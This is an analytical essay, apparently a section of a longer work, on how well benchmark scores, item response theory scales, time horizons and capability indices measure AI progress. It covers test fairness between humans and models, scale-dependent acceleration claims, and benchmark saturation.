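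Inferring what else a machine can do from how well it does one task can fail completely. Deep Blue could not play draughts or write a letter. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* recounts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that people generalize from what a machine does to a broader competence, as they would with a person, and that this is unjustified.

Language models are a harder case because their abilities do correlate. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Many public models are variants of a few originals, so 591 models are weaker evidence than 591 unrelated people would be. But the ECI would not predict benchmark scores as well as it does if models' abilities were unrelated.

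A correlation among models still doesn't justify reading a model's score as if it were a person's. Suppose that people who score 90 on a law exam typically score 85 at interviewing clients, while models with the same exam score typically get 50. Within each group, higher exam scores could always go with better interviewing. But an employer who used the human pattern to predict the interviewing score of a model with a 90 on the exam would expect an 85, which is typically 35 points too high.

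### Whether a test measures the same thing in both

Testing companies have long had to ask whether a test item works the same way for two groups of people, such as native speakers and immigrants. Because one group may be better at the subject, they compare how often people with the same total score in each group solve the item. If the item still favors one group, testers call this differential item functioning.

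Suppose that among people who got 30 of 40 items right, 80 percent of native speakers solved one item but only 50 percent of immigrants did. The odds of success are 4 to 1 for the native speakers and 1 to 1 for the immigrants, so the odds ratio is 4. The standard Mantel-Haenszel procedure averages such ratios over all the total scores. The American company ETS treats a ratio above about 1.9 as a large difference and has experts review the item. In Rasch's terms, the item is harder for the immigrants by 1.39 logits, the natural logarithm of 4. The item might be a mathematics problem that contains a rare word and therefore partly measures vocabulary.

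The method can find items that are out of line with the rest of the test, but it cannot detect an advantage shared by every item. If every item were one logit easier for one group for some irrelevant reason, that group would seem more able. This matters for AI because a language model that had seen the whole test during training would seem very able.

A second family of methods compares whole tests. The analyst checks whether the same items cluster in both groups, then whether each item is as closely related to the underlying ability in one group as in the other, and then whether people of equal ability in the two groups get equal scores. The analyst can compare the groups' averages only if the test passes all three checks.

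Researchers have checked whether human tests measure the same thing in language models as in people, and the tests have often failed. In 2023, Tom Sühr, Florian Dorner and colleagues gave language models personality questionnaires. The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, and their answers didn't separate into the five traits found in people. So a personality score computed from those answers doesn't mean what it would for a person.

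Questionnaires have no right answers, so this study is only indirect evidence about ability. Alona Strugatski and Giora Alexandron provided more direct evidence in 2025, using multiple-choice tests. A student who solves the hard items normally solves most of the easy ones, and item response theory can measure how far someone's answers depart from that pattern. The answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini departed far enough to help distinguish them from students' answers, and the chatbots also differed from each other. The researchers wanted to detect cheating, but their result also applies to milestones. Two test-takers with the same total can have solved different items, in which case equal scores are a poor reason to expect the same performance elsewhere.

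### Mistakes on easy questions

The best-known study of such mismatches is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 32 models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They worded each item in 15 ways. They also surveyed people and gave each item a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it.

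All the models made more mistakes on items that people find harder. But except for GPT-4 on the science questions, even the best models had no range of difficulty in which they were nearly always right. No Meta model reached 60 percent on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, and hardly at all on the easy ones. A model could add 50-digit numbers and then fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

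The newer models also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead. People asked to check the models' answers accepted many wrong ones. Errors by the model and by the checker were both rare only for easy additions and a broader range of anagrams.

These results describe models that are now at least three years old, and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues list dozens of similar failures by models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and the list can't show how often the models failed. By November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, judged it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he still found areas where it fell well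 behind people, but these gaps no longer involved simple errors and were therefore harder to describe.

Epoch AI has tried to measure these gaps by giving models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that such tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, whereas benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round with 65 percent each.

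In the November round, their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, finished 17 points apart despite being roughly tied on the ECI. According to Hong, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A human research assistant with these habits would be unlikely to match a leading model's test scores.

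The study covers one small employer, and different tasks might well have produced a smaller gap or reversed it. It is still direct evidence about whether test scores predict job performance, which most announcements of human-level performance leave untested.

### When an unfair test hides competence

A machine's failure can be as misleading about its abilities as a success. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers make this allowance for people and should make it for machines too. When a machine fails in a strange way, they need to find out whether it lacks the ability or something superficial kept it from using that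 ability.

One of Firestone's main examples is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people see no change, and a program will then label it an ostrich. The human eye can't register such small changes, so people may avoid the mistake partly because of the limits of their eyesight rather than because they know more about buses. The mistake therefore doesn't prove that the program lacks the ability to recognize a bus. Firestone recommends making the conditions equal, either by giving the machine limits like those of human senses or by testing people under the machine's restrictions. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google showed people altered images for well under a tenth of a second, and the alterations pushed people towards some of the same mistakes.

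*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the argument to language models. One example comes from tests of sentences with clauses nested inside one another. In earlier studies, language models did worse than people, and sometimes worse than chance, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind gave a larger model a short prompt with a few examples, and it did better than the people had.

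The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, that critics often judge machines against an inflated picture of human competence, forgetting how often people make the same kinds of silly mistakes they notice in programs. This is another reason to measure how people perform on the same items.

Firestone's distinction helps to sort the failures described above. Zhou and colleagues report that a model that failed at "Add 3913 and 92" might give the right answer to "3913 + 92 =". That model could do the sum, and the wording got in its way. KataGo's weakness looks like a real lack of knowledge. More time to think reduced its losses but didn't prevent them, and training on thousands of ring positions taught it those positions without the general idea. An unlucky choice of wording costs a user one answer, while missing knowledge can cost a game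 however the program is set up. (A user who doesn't know about the wording problem gets a wrong sum either way.)

Tasks that people find harder also tend to be harder for machines. Zhou and colleagues found a high correlation for nearly all their models and tasks, and METR's time horizon depends on a similar relation. However, *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that an AI system's success on standardized mathematics questions was unrelated to how hard people found them. People still expected a system that failed an easy question to fail harder ones, and one that solved a hard question to solve easier ones. The two studies may be compatible, because Zhou's items range from one-digit to 100-digit additions, while questions from a single kind of exam vary much less in difficulty. Human difficulty would then predict roughly what a machine can do, but not which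 of two similar questions it will get right.

### What the date of a milestone tells

A milestone that shows little about competence might still be evidence of how fast AI is improving. Forecasters once expected AI to pass through the human range very quickly. The blogger Scott Alexander explains their reasoning in *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*. They argued that a dull person is much closer to Einstein than either is to a mouse, so AI that took decades to get from mouse to dull person would reach Einstein soon after. Alexander found this convincing until he saw the histories of AI progress on particular tasks that Katja Grace had collected at AI Impacts.

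| Task | Range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any person | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Beginner to better than any person | More than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years (1998–2018) |
| Recognizing images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The figure for StarCraft comes from Korzekwa (2020) and the one for images from AI Impacts (2020). These figures suggest that machines often take decades to cross the human range, but the time depends on where we set the range's endpoints. In chess and Go, the range starts with people who have barely learned the rules, and much of it reflects years of practice rather than differences in talent. Among people who had all trained equally hard, the range would be narrower and a machine would cross it sooner. The figure for images covers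 a different kind of range, because even untrained people have been recognizing dogs and cars since childhood.

The early dates are also uncertain. AI Impacts' starting point for chess is a program rated about 800 in 1957, a figure it takes from an unsourced graph. If the figure is right, the first complete chess program already played like a human beginner.

If we take the ratings at face value, chess programs also improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best human player. The best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then to 3,558 in 2020, or 47 points a year. The year programs passed people depended on how good the best human players happened to be. If nobody had ever played better than 2,500, the same programs would have passed the best human about a decade earlier.

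The year in which programs became superhuman also depends on which event one counts. For chess, it could be 1997, when Kasparov lost, or 2006, based on Rybka's rating. For Go, Grace gives 2017 as a reasonable date, but that is hard to reconcile with Pelrine's victories over a program stronger than AlphaGo's human opponents if "superhuman" means that no person can win.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

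In mathematics, a person's success in solving a major problem has traditionally implied much more than the ability to solve that problem. In September 2026, a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, 2026: *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*), 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

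The medallists' argument concerns the same inference as the law exam example. When a mathematician solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified those ideas until they were fit for a textbook. The solver could usually explain the method and suggest what to try next. The medallists complain that companies often rush to announce AI solutions without writing them up properly, isolating the new methods or citing the work they build on. If mathematicians don't do that work, the ideas in the proof may never become part of the subject.

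The declaration doesn't dispute that the solutions are correct. Unlike a victory at Go, a valid proof can't be overturned by a later opponent, so the milestone fully supports the claim that the problem is solved. It is much weaker evidence that the system can do the rest of a mathematician's work. That would need separate tests, such as whether students can learn the method from the system's own explanation.

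Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. They accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof fills thousands of pages and no one person can fully absorb it. It may likewise take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces. That would be a reasonable division of labor, but the interpreters would then supply most of the understanding, and the fact that the system solved the problem would not measure it.

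## Whether equal steps on a scale mean equal gains in ability

Claims such as "AI progress is speeding up" and "the new model was only a small step" need an interval scale, on which a ten-point gain means about the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Anthropic needs such a scale when it checks its index for a bend that might show AI accelerating AI research, but an employer choosing between two models doesn't, because the better model scores higher on any scale.

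Percentage scores show most clearly that equal steps on a scale may not mean equal gains in ability. FrontierMath's original three levels contain 300 problems, so a model that solves 60 more than its predecessor gains 20 percentage points. The score is the same whether the model became much better at mathematics or learned one skill that those 60 problems happen to share, as Lizka (2026) points out in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*.

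### One set of answers, three trends

Item response theory corrects for the difficulty of the items, but it leaves the size of the steps open. Suppose the best model's ability is 1 logit in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. Progress looks steady. Now replace every ability and every difficulty with its exponential, and call the results a and d. Rasch's formula becomes

P = a / (a + d),

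which is the version with strength and hardness that Rasch started from. It predicts exactly the same answers, but the model's ability now goes from 2.7 to 7.4 to 20.1, and progress seems to accelerate. We could also express ability as the chance of solving a reference item of difficulty 0, and then progress seems to slow down.

| How we express ability | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | The two yearly gains |
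|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Exponential of the logits | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 4.7 and 12.7 |
| Chance of solving the reference item | 73% | 88% | 95% | 15 and 7 points |

On an item of difficulty 2, the model's chance of success is 27, 50 and 73 percent in the three years, whichever row we use. The rows also give the same chances for every other item, so test results can't give us a reason to prefer one row. If we require success to depend on ability minus difficulty, we have to use logits and can choose only the zero of the scale, but that requirement is a choice about how to write the formula rather than a finding about the models.

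Any transformation of the ability scale that keeps the order of the abilities will fit the answers equally well, provided the formula changes to match. Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, used this freedom in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory* (1975). In six sets of test results, he found that harder items tended to have steeper slopes. Success on them rose more quickly with each unit of ability, as it would if the top of the scale were compressed. Lord removed the pattern by transforming the scale.

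### A gap that depends on the scale

Economists faced the same problem when studying American schoolchildren. On the usual scores, the reading gap between Black and white children is modest when they start school and widens over the next few years. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) examined how much of that widening depends on the scale.

A simplified version of their example shows how the gap between two groups can depend on the size of each step. Suppose a test has four levels, from 0 to 3. Two children in one group are at levels 0 and 2, and two in another group are at levels 1 and 2. A year later, each child has moved up one level. If all the steps are equal, the gap between the groups hasn't changed. If the step from level 1 to level 2 is negligible, the gap has disappeared. If that step is the only one that matters, there was no gap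 in the first year and there is a large one in the second.

Bond and Lang looked for the scales that would make the real gap grow most and least while keeping the children in the same order. In one of their two surveys, the original scores showed a gap of 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten and 0.61 in third grade. They concluded in a 2012 draft that, without further assumptions, the change over those years could be anything from 0 to 0.6 standard deviations. Some of the most extreme scales are implausible because they have only one or two steps. But plausible scales also reversed the growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other.

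Some experts in educational measurement who were shown the work found it deeply disturbing, while others thought it couldn't be important. Both reactions are understandable. The work quotes the psychologist Thorndike, who wrote in 1966 that unequal units usually do little harm in rough studies of how two things are related, but matter a good deal more when measuring changes in a score. Most claims about AI progress are about such changes.

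### Lewis's criticism of each measure

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has a vertical axis on which equal distances mean equal gains in capability. A score indicates capability only if it reflects what the test measures, and what the test measures reflects what we care about. Loose connections are enough to show which of two models is probably better, but showing how much better requires both connections to be nearly exact. Both are nearly exact in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. They are less exact in a mathematics test, where someone who scores 6 out of 10 isn't necessarily 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

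The value of an extra point on a benchmark can depend entirely on the job. An autopilot that is right 99 percent of the time may be as useless as one that is right 90 percent, and all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it succeeded on only 1 percent of its attempts, and improving from 50 to 60 percent would matter much less than reaching that first 1 percent.

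Ratings have a real unit, the odds of winning. Lewis accepts that this works for games, where being good and winning are nearly the same thing, but it works less well elsewhere. Suppose Alice is 10 percent more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1 percent will almost always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50 percent or more will choose nearly at random. Ratings computed from these decisions would give Alice a large lead with the first employer and a small one with the second. Likewise, a model that beats another in 999 out of 1,000 coding contests may be only slightly better at coding.

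The size of a step on the ECI depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses to convert benchmark scores into capability. On that curve, going from 70 to 90 percent on a benchmark is a gain about 1.6 times as large as going from 50 to 70 percent, whereas on a straight line the two gains would be equal. Lewis notes that in Ho and colleagues' comparison, a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fitted the scores as well as the curve did, explaining 87 percent of the variation against the curve's 86. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the overall results hardly change. The models' ranks alone correlate with their ECI scores at about 0.97.

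Lewis objects more strongly to the assumption that benchmark curves differ only in position and slope. A chess test and a programming test may relate to general capability in different ways. Without this assumption, the data still determine an order, but not the distances.

Pretraining loss can be measured precisely, but Lewis expects equal reductions in loss to bring unequal gains in capability. Vocabulary size is similar, in that a learner who goes from 2,000 words to 3,000 improves far more than one who goes from 30,000 to 31,000. Nobody knows the shape of the relation between loss and capability.

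METR's time horizon comes closest to a natural unit, but it too has been criticized. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes measure capability, the 426-minute gain between these models is a greater advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same is true of any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones combined. Measured in doublings, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is only 1.3, compared with more than 6 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

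Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons reflects people more than AI, because the time a person needs seems to multiply with each step up in difficulty. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on some of the same tasks, but few of us would call the engineers ten times as capable. On this view, the logarithm of the time horizon is the better measure of ability, and progress looks much steadier.

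### Replies to the criticism

One commenter on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argued that the ECI and time horizons express the same progress in different units. The figures support this fairly well. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and METR's time horizon rose from 3.6 to 214 minutes, which is nearly six doublings. Each doubling therefore corresponds to about 4 ECI points, and a steady rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a horizon that grows roughly tenfold each year. The same progress looks gradual on a chart of the ECI and explosive on a chart of time horizons. Lewis also notes this difference, so the disagreement is only over whether it is a problem.

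Another commenter said that practically everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis. METR and Epoch AI do publish many of the same warnings, but Lewis denies Epoch AI's claim that equal ECI gains should in theory be equally impressive.

A third reply was that even temperature isn't simple. Gas thermometers and thermometers based on electrical conductivity agree only at the points where their makers calibrate them to match, and a quantum computer is much harder to cool by one degree near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers still use temperature because it helps them predict the outcomes they need. Lewis also hopes that AI measurement may develop as thermometry did, but points out that early thermometers disagreed only slightly. Some measures of AI show linear progress, while others show exponential progress.

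### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

The most thorough study of acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each. The simplest was a single straight line, meaning constant progress. The others were:

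- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line that may bend once
- a line with a slight logarithmic upward curve
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers tested each curve's predictions. They fitted the curve to the models released up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. They also ran versions that filled in the days between releases, so that a developer wouldn't seem to be progressing faster just because it released models more often.

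Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, the two separate lines predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate. It also warns that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Progress on other work may not have sped up.

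WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up in 2024 on both measures, by 90 percent on the ECI from April and by 40 percent on the time horizon from October. If the ECI were the logarithm of the time horizon with a different zero and unit, the two percentages should be the same. Either the estimates are imprecise, which is likely with so few leading models, or the number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon varies across the range.

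In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company also said it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI development, although AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. Epoch AI also finds a straight line on the ECI since September 2024. But a straight line on either index means constant progress only in that index's units.

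### Sudden bends and gradual curves

A change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't easily hide a sudden bend. Suppose the ECI rises by 6 points a year until a certain day and by 14 points a year afterwards. If we convert it into minutes of time horizon, the line still bends on that day, and the rate just after the bend is still 2.3 times the rate just before. The conversion multiplies both rates by the same number because the ECI is the same at that moment. Google DeepMind's steady index is therefore reasonable evidence against a large, sudden speed-up, if the index is sound. It is weaker evidence against a gradual one, because a scale slightly compressed at the top would make gradual acceleration look like a straight line.

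This defense works only if the scale itself doesn't bend. Lewis suspects that both the ECI and METR's scale bend at about the level models reached in 2024. The easiest quarter of METR's suite is mostly very short software tasks, and most of the rest are longer. Lewis finds that METR's scores began to rise faster roughly where models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. A long task resembles a chain of short steps that all have to succeed. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90 to 95 percent, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35 to 60 percent. Steady improvement would therefore appear to speed up once long tasks dominate the results.

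Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. WeirdML is a single test, so its content didn't shift, and it shows no acceleration. Lewis concludes that the ECI and the time horizon may share a distortion instead of confirming each other.

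Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since we would see the same thing if progress had really accelerated and the newer benchmarks separated models better. We also can't tell from the steeper slopes which way to correct the scale. Lord dealt with steep slopes among hard items by changing the scale until the slopes evened out. Doing this to the ECI would stretch the top and make recent progress look even faster, but Lewis suspects that the index already exaggerates that progress. A more useful check would be to score each model only on benchmarks older than the model and see whether the bend remains.

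### What survives a change of scale

Statements about order and dates don't depend on the size of the steps. For example, in Epoch AI's data the first open-weight model to score above o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, in July 2025, seven months after o1's release. That lag would still be seven months if we changed the spacing between ECI scores but kept the models in the same order.

| Statement | After a change of scale that keeps the order |
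|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 is more capable than o3 | Still true |
| Open-weight models took seven months to pass o1 | Still true |
| Two indices rank the models in the same order | Still true |
| The trend bent suddenly in 2024 | Still true if the change is smooth |
| Models improved more in 2025 than in 2024 | Can become false |
| Progress is exponential | Can become linear, or faster than exponential |

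The statements that survive can still be wrong for other reasons. For instance, two indices may agree only because they contain similar tests.

Lewis allows that, besides ranking things, we can sometimes tell that one gap is much larger than another. Most people would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland, although nobody has a proper unit of democracy. We can also be confident that AI improved more between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 than between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But we can't compare gains of similar size, and arguments about whether AI sped up or slowed down in a particular year usually depend on such comparisons.

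### Ways to choose a unit

One answer is to use whichever unit makes prediction simplest. On the ECI, a straight line has predicted well so far. The line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models released up to June 2026 gives 166 to 167 for October, and GPT-6 Astra, the leading model that month, scored 166. The same forecast on a stretched scale would need a more complicated curve. However, if we choose a scale because past progress forms a straight line on it, "progress has been steady" is true by construction, though a later departure from the line would still be informative.

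Data can also sometimes help to choose the curve. Chess statisticians replaced the bell-shaped curve behind Elo's original system because weaker players won more often than it predicted. AI benchmarks have too few reliable results near 0 and 100 percent to choose a curve this way. A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the scale measures an ability. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) gives the example of a test with one mathematics item and one reading item. A single number with four values can perfectly reproduce the four possible combinations of right and wrong answers, but a higher number wouldn't mean that someone was better at anything in particular.

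The other answer is to tie the scale to something outside the test. In a later paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for errors in the scores, the gap between Black and white children was large from the start and stayed roughly constant. This scale gives the steps a clear meaning, but only for someone who cares about years of education. Researchers also had to wait for the children to grow up.

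Besides the bits that C-test ONE uses, AI can be measured with several other outside quantities, including computing power. If a new training method matches an old model with a tenth of the computation, the method is ten times as efficient, and this ratio is meaningful because computation has a true zero. But Lewis points out that a model trained with ten times as much effective computation isn't necessarily ten times as capable.

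Lewis considers money the least bad measure. The price customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is, and a doubling of unemployment is easier to interpret than an ECI of 300. But economic figures arrive late and depend on much besides AI, such as competition and how quickly firms change their habits. They are also no safer to extrapolate. A commenter who likes revenue as a measure noted that on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

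Time saved measures AI's effect on work more directly than time horizons do. In 2025 and 2026, time horizons rose from about one hour to five. Over the same period, METR first found that programmers were about 20 percent slower with AI, then that they were about 20 percent faster, though the second figure comes with many caveats. A firm that pays programmers by the hour has more reason to use those percentages than the fivefold rise in time horizons.

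## What happens when AI outgrows the test

Suppose every item on a test has a difficulty of 1 in Rasch's model. Systems with abilities of 0 and 2 will solve 27 and 73 percent of the items, a gap of 46 points. Systems with abilities of 4 and 6 are just as far apart in ability but will solve 95 and 99 percent, a gap of 4 points. On a test with 100 items, the first gap is more than seven times its standard error, while the second is less than twice its standard error, so luck could easily hide it.

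A few mistakes in the answer key make this worse. Suppose five of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, so correct solutions to those questions count as failures. The two stronger systems would then score about 90 and 94 percent. An analyst who fit Rasch's model to these scores without knowing about the mistakes would estimate their abilities at 3.3 and 3.8 instead of 4 and 6. Even a system that never made a mistake would be estimated at only 3.9. If the weaker of the two had seen the test during training and learned to reproduce the five wrong answers, it would score about 95 percent and overtake the stronger one.

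Real benchmarks can reject correct answers. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

### Where a test measures best

Item response theory measures how much one answer tells us about ability, and calls this quantity the item's information. In Rasch's model it is

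information = P × (1 − P),

where P is the chance that the test-taker solves the item. If ability rises by a small amount, P rises by P(1 − P) times that amount. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is also P(1 − P). Information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second, which leaves P(1 − P).

An item's information is largest, at 0.25, when P, the probability of a correct answer, is one half. We learn very little from an answer we could have predicted almost with certainty. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so we can calculate how many items a test needs.

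| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information per item | Standard error with 100 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 1.23 | 3,760 |

A test that is much too hard is as uninformative as one that is much too easy, because P(1 − P) is the same for a 1 percent chance of success as for a 99 percent chance.

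The number of items in a test can therefore be misleading. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, but as *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out, the confidence interval for a model's horizon depends mostly on tasks of the length at which the model succeeds about half the time. For the strongest models, those are the longest tasks, and the suite has few of them.

### How fast tests fill up

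Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks to find out how common this problem is. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. For each benchmark they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, divided it by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, and calculated

saturation index = exp(−R²).

If the five models are tied, the index is 1. If the gap is twice its standard error, the index is 0.02. Twenty-nine benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which is classed as high saturation, and 14 of these were at 0.9 or more.

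The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, so a 400-item test counts as if it had 20. If the best model scores 95 percent on that test and the fifth best scores 93, the index is 0.93. With all 400 items it would be 0.24, which they class as low. They found that using the full number hardly changes the order of the benchmarks but leaves only 18 percent of them in the same one of five categories. The index also doesn't depend on high scores, so a benchmark can count as highly saturated even when the five best models all score near 20 percent.

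Their comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more useful to a test designer. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and large benchmarks were less saturated than small ones (partly because the formula gives large tests smaller standard errors). Keeping items private made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old.

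GPQA shows how quickly AI models can approach the maximum score on a difficult test written by experts. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023, with multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by people who had doctorates or were studying for them. Experts in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly, and GPT-4 answered 39 percent. On the hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond, experts recruited by OpenAI scored about 70 percent, and o1 outscored them in 2024. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 94 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 about 91 percent. The difference is six questions, well within the margin of error, and no later model can beat Gemini's score by more than about six percentage points.

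METR's suite was also running short of hard tasks by then. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February calls even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". The leading models could reliably do all but about a dozen of its tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80 percent. The estimate of that model's horizon, 12 hours, was therefore much less certain on the high side than on the low side, and the top of the interval was 5.5 times the estimate. Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact.

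### Why success leaves no upper limit

Success at a task shows that a system has at least roughly the ability the task requires. To put an upper limit on its ability, testers need tasks that it fails despite a fair chance to succeed. If a system solves all of a suite's 20 hardest tasks, we can be 95 percent confident that it would solve at least 86 percent of similar ones. But the suite can't rule out that it would also solve tasks ten times as long.

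METR (2026) reached this point in June with Claude Mythos 5. METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model with these tasks. But METR also saw the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this was a judgment based on several kinds of evidence, including some from Anthropic.

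The next assessment relied even less on METR's own tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It added a small number of evaluations. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based primarily on one strong test result and information from Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft of both summaries, and Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final text. Such evidence can be good, since a company knows things about its models that no test would reveal, but outsiders can't rerun an interview as they can a test.

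### Three different ceilings

Testers can run out of hard items even when people could still write harder ones. They can also run out of people who can do the task, or people who can judge whether an answer is right. These limits are separate, and which comes first depends on the scale.

| Scale | Limit it meets first | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and the ECI | Hardest item | The leading models solve nearly everything, and their order becomes uncertain |
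| Rank among people | Best available human | Every system that beats everyone gets the same rank |
| Time horizon | Hardest item, then best available human | The models stop failing, and testers can't time anyone on harder tasks |
| Ratings from votes or expert graders | Ability to check | The judges can't tell which answer is better |
| Ratings from chess or Go | None of the three | The rules decide who won, however strong the players are |
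| Pretraining loss | None of the three | The text supplies the answer, but the lowest possible loss is unknown |

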